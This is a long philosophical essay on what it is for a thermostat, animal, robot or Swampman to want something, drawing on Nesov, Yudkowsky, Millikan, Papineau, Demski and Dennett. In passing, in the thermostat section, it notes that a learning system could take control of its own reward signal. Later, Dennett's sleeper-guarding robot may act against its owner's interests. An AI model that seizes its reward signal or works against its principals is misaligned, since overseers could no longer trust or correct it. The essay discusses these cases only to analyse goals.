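In 2011, in comments on Scott Alexander's robot and on a related essay, Vladimir Nesov proposed a test that separates a goal from the information about it. Let A be an agent's action and O some fact about the world, such as the temperature of a room. O depends on A, because each possible action would lead to some temperature. By this test, O is the agent's goal to the extent that this dependence explains why the agent does A. If a woman presses the left-hand button because it warms the room, she should switch to the right-hand one once she learns that the wires have been swapped.

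The fuller version, in the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, excludes some trivial goals. If someone presses a button, one result is that she has pressed it. Every action has a result of this kind, so it cannot explain why she chose this one.

The test also stops a source of information from counting as the goal. An agent may learn the temperature from a thermometer, and a faulty thermometer will affect what it does. But if its goal is a warm room, it chooses actions for their effect on the room, not the thermometer. Nesov was replying to the worry that people's choices depend on how others describe the options. Someone may choose a medical programme because of the wording, but not in order to change the wording.

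Consider a thermostat that can run either the furnace or a small electric coil next to its own sensor. The room is at 60°F.

| Action | Room temperature | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|
| Run the furnace | 70°F | 70°F |
| Run the coil | 60°F | 70°F |

Suppose a thermostat can run either a furnace that heats the room or a coil that heats only its sensor, and it chooses by predicting the results. A thermostat that aims at a reading of 70°F will run the coil if that takes less energy, since either device can produce the reading. One that aims at a room temperature of 70°F will run the furnace. If the furnace breaks down, the first thermostat will switch to the coil, but the second won't, because the coil can't heat the room. In a house without a coil, the two might behave identically for years. The same difference can arise in a learning system that can take control of its own reward signal.

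Commenters on Alexander's essay disagreed about a case of this kind. Wei Dai described a robot that chooses the shots it predicts will leave the fewest blue cells on a grid. The grid contains no camera, so the robot as described would not destroy its own camera. One commenter thought that with a good enough model it would find a mirror and do so, because it wants to avoid seeing blue.

An ordinary thermostat fails Nesov's test. If we connect its switch to an air conditioner, it still closes the switch at 70°F, so the switch's effect on the room does not explain what the thermostat does. The bacterium fails too, because it follows north even when north leads to oxygen. On this test, neither has a goal anywhere along the chain. A rat that presses a lever for food passes if it stops pressing once the lever no longer produces any. Nesov meant to develop the idea further but reported that his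 draft was no good, so the central notion of dependence remained informal.

Something like the test does apply to how these systems came about. An engineer would have wired the thermostat differently if closing the switch had cooled the room. If swimming north had taken bacteria into oxygen, those with reversed magnets would have survived instead. In both cases, a fact about results explains how the system is built, but not what it does on a given day. As-if design concerns explanations of how a system is built. A goal that explains how an animal is built may therefore differ from the goal, if any, that explains its choices.

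### Sweet food, company and descendants

The difference is greatest for the most distant results. Nearly everything about an organism's body makes sense if we suppose that someone designed it to leave descendants, so the as-if design criterion seems to imply that every organism wants descendants. But people want sweet food and company, many want no children, and those who want children seldom want as many as possible.

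Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) takes its title from a remark by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most critical foods. In rich countries today, those foods are plentiful and do harm, but the taste has not changed. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* adds that if taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

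Yudkowsky separates the cause of a taste bud from its shape and its consequences. The cause is a long series of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and had children. The shape is a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make a person want more food like what they just ate. The consequences now include eating chocolate, getting fat and perhaps having fewer children. Only the shape is in the person, and it contains no reference to children.

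For teleosemantics, the obvious answer is Papineau's idea of a specific function. Thirst is for water, not survival, and desires for sex and social esteem have fulfilled their function once the person gets the sex or esteem, whether or not children follow. This rules out distant results, but ruling out the earlier effects of a desire is harder. Hunger first causes muscle movements, which are not what the animal wants. Papineau's rule selects the most immediate effect at the level of analysis where the desire counts as a single part, so the answer depends on how we divide the animal into parts.

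A defender of as-if design could propose a more exact goal: people are as though designed to leave descendants in the conditions of fifty thousand years ago. This explains the taste for sugar much better than the goal of leaving descendants today, but it is still the wrong goal, because it implies that people want to have children in the Stone Age. Yudkowsky considers the similar idea that people do what would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer society. He objects that people do not ask themselves what would have done so, and that much of what they do now, such as eating chocolate, has no ancestral counterpart. The defender can accept both points, since as-if design does not require people to ask themselves anything.

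A better answer distinguishes what an engineer wants from what the engineer makes a machine pursue. Alexander's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example that evolution instilled hunger in him, and he figured out for himself that he could open his fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. An engineer who wanted a machine to reproduce, but could not foresee fridges, might also give it appetites and leave it to find ways of satisfying them. The machine would be as though designed both to reproduce and to seek food, but only the second describes what its intelligence is for.

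To use this answer, we have to add an idea from tests of steering to the criterion. The goal of an appetite is roughly the last link in the chain that the animal adjusts its behaviour to secure. If the fridge is empty, a hungry man goes to the shop, and if the shop is shut, he tries a neighbour. Once he has eaten, he digests the food without having to plan anything more. People who use contraception adjust their behaviour to prevent conception, the link after sex, whereas a couple trying for a baby adjust theirs to bring it about, so they want a child as well as sex.

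The same method can help with the near end, though it may give different answers for different people. Someone who chooses a diet drink wants sweetness without the calories. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay tried to get only the taste of chocolate by chewing M&Ms and spitting them out for 15 minutes a day. After three days he no longer much liked chocolate, and he did not start eating it again for more than a year. He concluded that the pleasure of chocolate must depend partly on digesting it. Another commenter suggested that spitting food out makes it less appealing, so the experiment does not show whether he had wanted the taste or the meal.

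## Whether wanting depends on history

Nearly everything that is as if designed for some result has a history that explains why. Either people made it for that result, or selection favoured its ancestors because they produced it. So as-if design and teleosemantics usually both imply that an animal wants something, even when they differ on what it wants. When a thing has the right structure but no such history, they differ on whether it wants anything at all.

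Davidson imagined such a case in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him, made of different molecules. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and carries on writing philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognize the friends, because he has never met them, and means nothing by the word "house", because he never learned it. Davidson did not see how Swampman could have any thoughts.

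Suppose Davidson was craving coffee when the lightning struck. Swampman asks the first person he meets for the nearest coffee shop. Applied to this craving, the argument runs:

1. Swampman acts just as Davidson would have acted.
2. Swampman has no history of selection.
3. A state can be about coffee, or anything else, only if it has such a history.
4. So Swampman does not want coffee, or anything else.

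Critics of teleosemantics think someone who acts like this obviously wants coffee, so they reject premise 3. The as-if design criterion supports them, since Swampman's brain, legs and voice work together to get coffee just as well as Davidson's did. Tests of steering support them too, because Swampman will find another way to the shop if the road is closed.

Swampman lacks both an evolutionary past and a personal one, and Davidson was concerned with the personal one. In a footnote, he allowed that an accidentally created object could come to think, and said that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire the right causal history. Ruth Millikan had imagined a similar double in 1984, and said it would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes because its evolutionary history was wrong.

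### Accepting that Swampman wants nothing

Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, still accepted that conclusion. She argues that psychology can generalize about human beings because they are alike for a reason, namely that their genes are copies from a common pool and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Swampman is like Davidson only because they share an inner structure, and no process connects him with the rest of humanity. His organs have no functions either. If his brain would make good soup for cannibals, she says, that is as much its function as thinking. He therefore has no correct or incorrect way to use his brain, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and Millikan concludes that he does not think.

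Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, illustrates the historical view of function with a man having a heart attack. A duplicate of him appears with the same blocked artery. On this view, something is wrong with the man but not with the duplicate, whose heart was never supposed to pump. This is hard to accept, since clearing the artery would help both equally.

Millikan's better argument is that Swampman's present dispositions do not determine what his thoughts are about. He seems to want to see Davidson's wife, since he would be satisfied if she came in. But he might also mistake her sister for her, or fail to recognize her in a good disguise. A friend he seems to miss may have a lookalike in Australia who would satisfy him equally well if she moved to Berkeley. Millikan argues that we need history to decide which of these possible encounters count. Unlike Davidson, Swampman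 has never learned to recognize particular people in particular conditions.

The argument is most convincing for wants that concern one particular person. A craving for coffee is not for any particular cup, so it matters less that Swampman is disposed to respond in the same way to identical cups.

### The comparison with water

David Papineau argues in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001) that an imagined Swampman cannot refute teleosemantics. He compares the theory with the claim that water is H₂O. We identify water by its role, as the clear, tasteless liquid that people can drink, and chemists discovered that H₂O plays that role. We can imagine a world where some other liquid, XYZ, plays it, but this does not refute the claim that water is H₂O. Similarly, we identify desires by their role in producing behaviour, and teleosemantics claims that states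 with a history of selection play that role in the actual world. Papineau says the theory would be false if there were plenty of real Swamppeople.

Papineau had previously said that a good theory may overrule our intuitions about Swampman. Then a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first replied that Swamppeople might be conscious, which would be reason enough not to kill them. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. People object more strongly to killing a creature that makes plans and forms relationships, which Swamppeople could not do if they had no beliefs or desires. Papineau agreed that killing them would clearly be wrong. He thinks this is because we care about the role rather than what plays it, just as someone dying of thirst in a desert would not turn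 down a pool of XYZ.

On this view, whether Swampman wants coffee depends on how the word "want" works. He has no wants if it always refers to the kind of state that plays the role in our world, but he does if it refers to whatever plays the role in the imagined situation. Papineau thought in 2001 that teleosemantics could accept either answer. That protects the theory from the Swampman objection, but limits it to explaining what wants are in actual creatures, not what anything would need in order to want something.

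In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) takes a firmer position in response to an objection from Peter Schulte. Water is the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but being H₂O is what makes it water, because that explains how water behaves. A history of selection doesn't seem to explain how mental states behave, since Swampman's mental states behave just like Davidson's without such a history.

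Papineau replies that what makes something a member of a kind need only explain why the kind's features occur together. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, large mouths and the ability to swoop, because selection shaped each of them to catch insects in flight. Animals that represent things also share features, such as the ability to recognize the same thing from different angles and to adjust their responses through learning. Papineau argues that they share these features because selection shaped them all to fit their behaviour to their circumstances. He identifies representation with having this kind of history, and concludes that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

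This explains well why so many animals have these features together. But Swampman has them too, by luck, and can use them to find coffee, so the history that explains why the features are common need not be part of what they are.

Other philosophers doubt that teleosemanticists can ignore Swampman just because he is imaginary. *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters, 2014) offers a version of the objection meant to work without a fictitious creature. *What Really Lives in the Swamp?* (Richmond, 2025) compares the thought experiment with common kinds of scientific experiment, and treats Swampman as an illustration of scientific reasoning rather than as an example of a scientific kind. To find out what makes a frog snap, a researcher can remove one feature of a fly at a time. We can likewise remove Davidson's history and ask whether we can still explain the walk to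 the coffee shop. It seems we can still say that Swampman turned left because he wanted coffee and a stranger had told him to turn left.

### What a function consists in

In a dialogue with Petersen and Wentworth, Ramana Kumar says that evolution explains how anything as unlikely as a heart came to exist. He thinks this is a different question from what about a heart gives it the function of pumping, and a heart in a swamp duplicate pumps too. Christopher Boorse made a similar point in 1976, in a passage that Lalor quotes. He argued that if we discovered that lions had arisen by a single enormous accident, we would not withdraw everything we say about the functions of their parts.

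Steve Petersen imagines a duplicate of Kumar asking for a coffee shop. He finds it a bit odd to say the duplicate is thinking about coffee, which it has never come across. But if the duplicate says the swamp smells terrible, he thinks it really is thinking about the swamp and its smell.

A defender of history can reply that some properties depend on a thing's origin. A forged banknote is a forgery even if it matches a real one exactly. But a banknote's origin affects how people treat it, since they refuse it once they know it is forged. Swampman's origin makes no such difference to how his craving works. He would be shocked to learn about the lightning, but so would Davidson if someone convinced him of the same story.

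History can still help us predict what a thing will do. Papineau gives the example of a spinning wheel originally built as a bicycle. Unless we already know everything about how the wheel works, knowing its origin helps us understand its quirks. But history is useful here as evidence about the present structure, and an imaginary history can be equally useful. Davidson spoke French with an accent, and Swampman has the accent we would expect from an English speaker who had learned French, although he never learned it.

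### Historical and structural optimization

In Abram Demski's version of teleosemantics, a thing means whatever some process of optimization, not necessarily evolution, has fitted it to reflect. A street map and the streets match each other, but the map is about the streets because somebody drew it to fit them. Lies seem to be a counterexample, since someone who says that the sun is green today has not fitted those words to the sun. Demski replies that other people keep the words fitted to the world through norms against lying and by correcting one another. For example, if he calls a hose a "wire", someone will tell him that's the wrong word.

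Demski had remarked that his version could allow Swampman's thoughts to have meaning, because they would be well understood as optimized to match the world, just as we can explain a chess grandmaster's moves by the desire to win. James Diacoumis objected that nothing had optimized Swampman's thoughts. In reply, *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes two senses of optimization. A thing is historically optimized if some process optimized it. It is structurally optimized if its features fit some purpose, as the as-if design criterion requires, whatever its history. When Swampman appears, his thoughts are structurally but not historically optimized. Demski sees a reasonable case for basing meaning on either kind.

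If meaning requires historical optimization, Swampman's first thoughts are about nothing. Demski could mostly accept this, because a Swampman is extremely unlikely to arise. But if every purpose comes from an earlier optimizer, we also need to explain where purpose began. The structural account avoids this problem because a process that optimizes slightly can arise by chance and select for others that optimize better, so purpose can develop by degrees.

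The drawback of the structural account is that it lets accidents have meaning. Gas particles are always rearranging, and there is so much gas in the universe that some of it will at some point spell out "1+1=2". On this account, that gas means that one and one make two. One could object that we predict gas much better by assuming it moves at random. Demski doubts that this helps, because assuming that someone meant to write a sum works very well for that one patch of gas at that one moment. But he is not sure we should judge the patch on its own.

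We also have good reason to consider the rest of the gas. Suppose the chance that a patch spells out the sum is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Describing the patch as random then takes 100 bits, while describing it as the work of someone writing a sum might take only 20. But if we had to search about 2¹⁰⁰ patches to find it, the description with a writer also needs 100 bits to specify which patch it was. That makes it 20 bits longer overall than describing all the gas as random.

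The same calculation would count against Swampman at first, if the universe were so large that chance was likely to produce one somewhere. But the gas soon drifts apart, and we can't predict what it will do next by supposing that someone wrote the sum. If we suppose that Swampman wants coffee, we can predict where he will be in ten minutes and what he will order. The more he does, the more this supposition shortens our description of him.

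One of Demski's commenters said that whoever invented the thought experiment optimized both Swampman and the accidental inscription. Most people who formed by chance would have nonsense for memories, the commenter argued, and the inventor picked one whose memories made sense. Demski was tempted by a similar idea. But choosing which imaginary accident to describe doesn't act on anything in the story. If it counted as optimization, nobody could describe a well-organized creature that nothing had optimized.

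### Content without selection

Diacoumis argues that the structural account is no longer teleosemantics, because it doesn't treat a history of optimization as part of what gives a state its content. Demski thinks this is probably right about how philosophers have used the word, but says the account keeps the insight he cares about.

Diacoumis also wants to avoid saying that the gas means anything. He keeps the producer and consumer of teleosemantics but drops the requirement that selection shaped them. On his proposal, a state has content if one mechanism produces it and another currently uses it in the right way. Nothing in the gas produces the sum for anything else to use. Someone who read the sum would understand it, but the content would be in the reader. Swampman has the same working mechanisms as other people, so his states have content.

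The proposal works well for desires. Swampman's craving for coffee sends him to a shop, but if the gas happened to spell out "bring coffee", it still would not want coffee, because nothing in it would use those words to get any.

Diacoumis admits that his proposal may make content depend only on what is inside a creature, a view many philosophers reject. He also admits that it is unclear which consumer matters, since several mechanisms may benefit from the same signal. Swampman's craving, for example, leads him to walk, which brings coffee to his stomach and caffeine to his brain. Swampman has no history, so we cannot ask which of these results explains why creatures have such cravings.

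We may be able to work out what Swampman wants from his present behaviour alone. As with the hungry man and his fridge, we can look for the last step that he adjusts his behaviour to secure. That step is drinking the coffee, so that is what he wants.

Papineau describes success semantics, another theory that does without history. On this theory, a desire is for the outcome that typically results from it and brings it to an end. But Swampman's craving is only a minute old and has had no typical results yet. We would have to ask what would result from it in suitable conditions, which again raises Millikan's question about which conditions count. The theory also has trouble with hopeless desires like Hobbes's.

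### The first cup of coffee

Someone who thinks wanting requires a history can still say that Swampman will soon want coffee. Davidson allowed that Swampman could eventually acquire the right history. Demski suggests that this might happen quickly, because Swampman's brain would start optimizing his thoughts as he looked around.

Lalor thinks a single act can be enough. He imagines that a duplicate of himself appears with its hand about to wave away a fly. If there is a fly, the sight of it keeps the hand moving; otherwise the duplicate soon stops. Lalor argues that the brain states controlling the hand are now about the fly, because their fit with the fly explains why they continue. He compares the duplicate to someone who rides a bicycle perfectly on her first attempt. We would still say she was riding it, even though she had never practised.

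In Lalor's example closest to the coffee case, the duplicate seems to want to climb a beech tree but has never come across one. It asks a passer-by where to find one, and the answer connects it with beeches through the passer-by's use of the word "beech". He suggests that the desire might be about beeches even earlier, once feedback begins to guide the search. The duplicate would quickly correct itself if it noticed it was asking a lamp post.

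Lalor says that Millikan and Karen Neander deny that this would be real learning. They think learning depends on basic abilities, such as perceiving edges, that get their content from evolution, so Swampman could acquire only replicas of desires. Lalor replies that a tree's edges come into focus within a few movements of Swampman's eyes, and that the match between Swampman's brain activity and those edges then helps explain why the activity continues. Lalor sees no reason why this causal history should count for less than an evolutionary one, and anyone who already treats learning as a form of selection will find it hard to disagree.

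A theory that bases wanting on learning has difficulty with the time before any feedback. Suppose Swampman finds a coffee shop on Monday, enjoys the coffee and goes back on Tuesday. Monday's coffee helps explain why he goes back, so the theory can say that he wants coffee on Tuesday. But he behaved in much the same way on Monday, when he asked a stranger for directions and took a detour round a closed road. It would be strange to say that he wanted coffee only on the second day. Lalor can reply that the desire began on Monday, when the stranger's directions started to guide him, but Swampman was already trying to get coffee when he asked for them.

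Taken by itself, Dretske's account of desire as a tendency to learn implies that Swampman wants coffee from the beginning, because even before his first cup he is disposed to repeat whatever gets him coffee. Dretske, however, denied that Swampman's states have content.

Personal history seems more important when the want concerns a particular person. Suppose after his coffee Swampman goes to Davidson's house, hoping to see Davidson's wife, and a woman who looks exactly like her opens the door. In his place, Davidson would not have got what he wanted, even if he never discovered the mistake. It is much harder to say this of Swampman, who has never met either woman. If he had already spent an evening with Davidson's wife, there would be some reason to say that he wanted to see her in particular.

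## The intentional stance and whether there is a fact of the matter

Davidson's friends cannot tell Swampman from him, so they can predict what Swampman will do by asking what a sensible person with Davidson's beliefs and desires would do. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. He holds that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way.

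### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett introduced the stance in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of someone playing chess against a computer. The player can try to predict the computer's next move in three ways.

From the physical stance, she would apply the laws of physics to the machine's current state and trace the effects through every component until the machine printed a move. This would work in principle, but there are far too many components to trace. The physical stance is more useful when something has gone wrong. Anyone can predict, for example, that the computer will do nothing if it isn't plugged in.

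From the design stance, she ignores the computer's materials and follows the steps of its program. Her prediction will be right as long as the machine works properly.

By 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. A player's best hope was to assume that the computer would make the best move it could, and to work out what that move was. A player who takes this intentional stance has to consider the computer's goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and its information. If that includes the fact that she can't see four moves ahead, its best move may be a trap that would be pointless against a stronger player. These predictions fail when the machine breaks down or its program plays badly.

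In 1971 Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic. A computer's opponent can use the intentional stance, its programmer the design stance and its repairman the physical stance, without contradicting one another. He thought the predictions would be the same whether people called what they ascribed to the computer beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". In *True Believers* (1981), he went further and argued that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. He wrote that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

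### What the intentional stance adds to design

Like the design stance, the as-if design criterion relates a thing's structure to a purpose, so both apply to hammers and livers as well as to whole animals. If we know what a hammer is for, we can predict what will happen when someone swings it at a nail, but asking what information the hammer has about the nail doesn't help. When we take the intentional stance, we predict that a system will do whatever best serves its goal according to the information it has, so the stance is useful only for systems that respond to information. Responding to information could be the further condition that the as-if design criterion needs to separate wanting from merely having a function.

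Two of Dennett's examples show why information matters. Suppose a mouse has learned to get food by taking exactly four steps and pressing a bar with its nose, and an experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away. We expect the mouse to take a fifth step, because it wants the food and can see where the bar is. If it had learned only a series of movements, it would jab its nose into empty air. Now suppose a man has learned to press the button under the longer of two lines. If arrowheads at the ends of the lines make the shorter one look longer, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, he will press the wrong button. To predict this, we need to know what he believes as well as what he wants.

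We therefore have to work out beliefs and desires together, and Dennett accepts that this is circular. He starts by attributing the desires a creature ought to have, such as desires for food, comfort and survival, and the beliefs it ought to have about things it has met. He relies on natural selection having made creatures rational enough for this to work. Anyone who attributes a bizarre or harmful desire has to explain how the creature came to have it.

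Dennett once described the intentional stance as a limiting case of the design stance, in which we assume only that the system has the best possible design. Millikan objects that a good design need not be a rational one. Tortoises have outlasted nearly every other large animal by growing shells and pulling their heads in when there is danger, but they handle most situations with the same few tricks. A more rational animal can respond differently to the same immediate stimulus depending on the wider situation, usually to its own advantage.

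Millikan also thinks the design stance is more basic than the intentional stance. When we watch a creature behave sensibly for an hour, we see only a tiny part of what rational behaviour would involve. She argues that we expect it to go on behaving sensibly because we assume that selection designed it to. Similarly, if the visible corner of a sheet of paper has marks that look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, we expect the rest of the sheet to show the rest of Stockholm only because we assume that somebody drew a map.

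This explains why our predictions are reasonable in ordinary cases. But if we examined Swampman's brain and found that it matched Davidson's, we would have just as good a reason to expect him to keep behaving sensibly, even though nothing had designed him.

### The vending machine in Panama

In the 1980s Dennett used a soft-drink machine to argue that a state's content can depend on how we interpret it. The machine's makers built it in the United States to accept quarters. A quarter puts its coin detector into a state, Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs also produce Q, and we count these as errors because the machine's makers and owners want it to detect quarters.

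Someone then moves the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have a different design from American quarters but the same weight, thickness, diameter and material, so they also produce Q. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but in Panama accepting a quarter-balboa is correct, and an American quarter now counts as a fake.

Dennett follows Millikan in saying that selection determines whether the machine is right or wrong about the first quarter-balboa it accepts. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, it is right. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first response means nothing, though later ones may mean something once people rely on it. Looking inside the machine would not help, even if it contained a counter that had recorded ten years of American quarters.

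Few people would mind if there were no definite answer for a vending machine. When Dennett proposed discussing such an example, Jerry Fodor said at once that it was irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality.

Dennett thinks people are not so different. He imagines a planet with animals called schmorses, which only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell from horses. A man taken there without his knowledge sees a schmorse and thinks it is a horse. He may have a false belief about horses or a true belief about schmorses. Dennett denies that there has to be a fact about which belief the man has, though many philosophers think there must be one, even if nobody can find it out. The same question arises about desires, since it may be unclear whether riding a schmorse would give the man what he wanted.

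### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett's second argument is about a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over 400 years, and the sleeper can't count on distant descendants to provide them. A well-supplied fixed building might work, but somebody could decide to put a freeway through it. The sleeper therefore builds a giant robot that carries the capsule, looks for energy and moves away from danger.

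Nobody will be awake to give the robot orders, so it has to make its own plans. Other people's robots may compete with it for fuel, so it must be able to judge when to cooperate. It may take on projects that last a century, and some of them may be unwise. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission.

From this story Dennett argues as follows.

1. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, then so does the robot, however clever it is.
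2. The robot stands to the sleeper as people stand to their genes, since natural selection built people as "survival machines" (Richard Dawkins's phrase) that preserve genes.
3. So if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.

People often act against the interests of their genes, but this doesn't defeat the argument, because the robot can also act against the sleeper's interests.

Genes do not think or want anything, so it is puzzling how our intentionality could come from them. Dennett replies that it comes from the process of natural selection, which he says has original intentionality if anything does. Selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, so there was a reason for hearts long before anyone could think of it.

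Dennett goes further and argues that when two accounts of an organ's function have equally good support, no further fact decides between them. Human engineers can sometimes tell us what they intended a part to do, but no one can tell us this about an evolved organ. He concludes that if functions can be indeterminate in this way, so can the contents of our beliefs and desires.

### Whether minds have goals of their own

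John Searle rejects the comparison between people and the robot. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he distinguishes intrinsic features, which exist independently of any observer, from observer-relative ones. He thinks some mental states have intrinsic intentionality. On this view, a thirsty person really wants water, while the robot only behaves as if it wanted fuel.

Van Moer argues that many philosophers confuse original with intrinsic intentionality. A child's blood type comes from her parents but doesn't depend on what anyone thinks it is. Similarly, our wants could derive from natural selection and still be independent of any observer. The story of the robot therefore supports only Dennett's first conclusion, that our intentionality is derived. He needs the claim that functions are indeterminate to support the second. Millikan can accept that selection gave us our wants while insisting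 that the history of selection usually determines what they are.

Fred Dretske replies that engineers could build something that acquired original intentionality through learning, but not something that had it from the beginning. The sleeper's robot might therefore acquire its own goals after some years of learning from its surroundings. Dennett responds that if learning can give a state its content within one lifetime, natural selection should be able to do the same over many generations.

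Dretske accepts that on his view there are no innate beliefs. This is easier to believe of some animals than others. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to push any other eggs out of the nest, which leaves it with no competitors for food, but the chick surely has no idea of this. Dennett thinks there is a reason for what it does, and that animals can appreciate such reasons to different degrees, whereas for Dretske an animal either acts on a reason or it doesn't.

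Fodor wants to explain content without relying on selection. Suppose someone sees a cow and mistakes it for a horse. On Fodor's theory, cows can make her think "horse" only because horses do, but horses would make her think "horse" even if cows never did. This difference is supposed to show that her thought is about horses. Dennett asks why the thought is not about horses and anything else that looks like a horse, and doubts that Fodor can answer without mentioning what her mind is designed to do.

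Fodor and Dennett continued the dispute in the 1990s. In *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin*, Fodor (1996) argued that the intentionality of minds is quite different from anything that natural selection provides. In *Granny versus mother nature*, Dennett answered that evolution can explain how meaning arises by small steps from things that have none, just as it explains how living things arose from non-living ones. This is a good reply to the claim that meaning must come from earlier meaning, but it doesn't show that meaning is indeterminate, because meaning might have arisen gradually and still be as definite as Fodor believes.

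### Patterns in behaviour

If there are no deeper facts about what people want, wants may seem to exist only in an observer's interpretation. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to avoid this conclusion with the example of a picture made of 900 dots. The dots form alternating black and white bars, but some are the wrong colour.

Describing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. As with the thirty switches, naming the pattern and listing the exceptions can be shorter. This takes about 80 bits if nine dots are wrong and about 735 if 225 are, but about 905 if half are. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody ever finds that description. Wentworth's test for purposes uses the same idea, but Dennett applies it to beliefs and desires.

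More than one pattern can be real. Suppose two people, Jones and Brown, bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones assumes that the bars will continue, and is right two times in three. Brown has found a complicated pattern in what Jones treats as noise. He is right 95 times in 100, but his calculations are so slow that he makes one bet for every three of Jones's. If they bet a dollar each time at even odds, Jones wins $100 in the time it takes Brown to win $90. Each can choose a pattern according to how much time he has and how much a mistake would lose him, but he can't choose whether his bets succeed. Dennett points out that astrologers also think they see patterns, but that no one has become rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them.

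He gives a more elaborate example from John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, is on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. One could build a computer out of these cells and program it to play chess, though it might need about ten trillion of them. An observer could predict the whole grid perfectly by applying the rule to every cell. If she realized that the cells were playing chess, she could instead predict much of what they would do by working out the best move. She would sometimes be wrong, but she would save an enormous amount of calculation.

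Dennett calls his position mild realism. Fodor thinks beliefs and desires are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them. Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that scientists will stop using beliefs and desires in explanations. Dennett thinks both views go beyond the evidence. Slors (2015) doubts that patterns of behaviour are enough to make intentional states real. He thinks these states also need a basis that doesn't depend on anyone ascribing them, and acknowledges that such a basis would resemble the original intentionality Dennett rejects.

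### Thermostats and lecterns

An obvious objection is that the intentional stance lets us attribute beliefs and desires to almost anything. Dennett considers the lectern he is standing at. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. He replies that we already knew it wouldn't move and chose the belief and desire to fit, so they don't help us predict anything new.

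Dennett accepts that a thermostat has beliefs and desires in a minimal sense, but he says they are hardly about temperature, since the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. Suppose we give the thermostat eyes that can recognize people shivering, ears so that someone can tell it the room is cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. We also let it choose its fuel, buy it from the cheapest dealer and check the windows for draughts. We could no longer use this device to control a train. As we add such abilities, fewer interpretations fit, until it becomes hard to deny that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. Dennett thinks there is no point at which it suddenly begins to represent the world.

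This is a plausible account of how wanting could come in degrees, but the reply about the lectern creates a problem for the ordinary thermostat. An engineer who understands the metal strip can already predict what the thermostat will do, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds almost nothing. Bennett would exclude the thermostat for a similar reason, because a single mechanism explains everything it does. Dennett could answer that the pattern in its behaviour is real even if the engineer can predict the behaviour without it. But then he can't exclude the lectern just because we don't need the stance to predict it. He should say instead that a lectern's behaviour is so simple that no observer would gain anything from the stance.

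### Martians who can predict every particle

Robert Nozick raised the opposite problem. He imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict human behaviour from the movements of particles. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, just as an engineer does not need to attribute them to a thermostat. If having wants depends on being predictable from the intentional stance, we might seem to have wants only from the point of view of less intelligent observers.

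Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. They have still missed a real pattern if they don't see that he could have placed the same order with different movements and words, and that the effect on the market would have been much the same.

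Dennett then imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. They hear Mrs Gardner answer a phone call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people, one of them with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among many other things, how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and avoid a collision. It can't understand how the human managed without this information.

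Even if a perfect predictor also knew what would have happened if the broker had used different words, it would still be missing a way to group these possibilities. That grouping is what Dennett means by a pattern, and it is more than a convenience because it doesn't depend on who notices it. Physicists face a similar question about how a continuous fluid relates to the particles that make it up. Wallace (2024) applies Dennett's idea to such cases and concludes that it is only part of the answer.

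Unlike Petersen's appeal to what ordinary humans find useful, Dennett's reply explains why a person's goals would still be real if everyone had unlimited computing power. It also answers Filan's complaint about programs whose every step someone can predict.

### Two accounts of the same person

Dennett also imagines that Jones and Brown have different accounts of the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. The accounts mostly agree, and over the years they predict her behaviour equally well, but they go wrong on different occasions. Brown's account implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Brown is right this time, but Jones can treat his mistake as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that there might be no fact about which account describes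 her real beliefs and desires.

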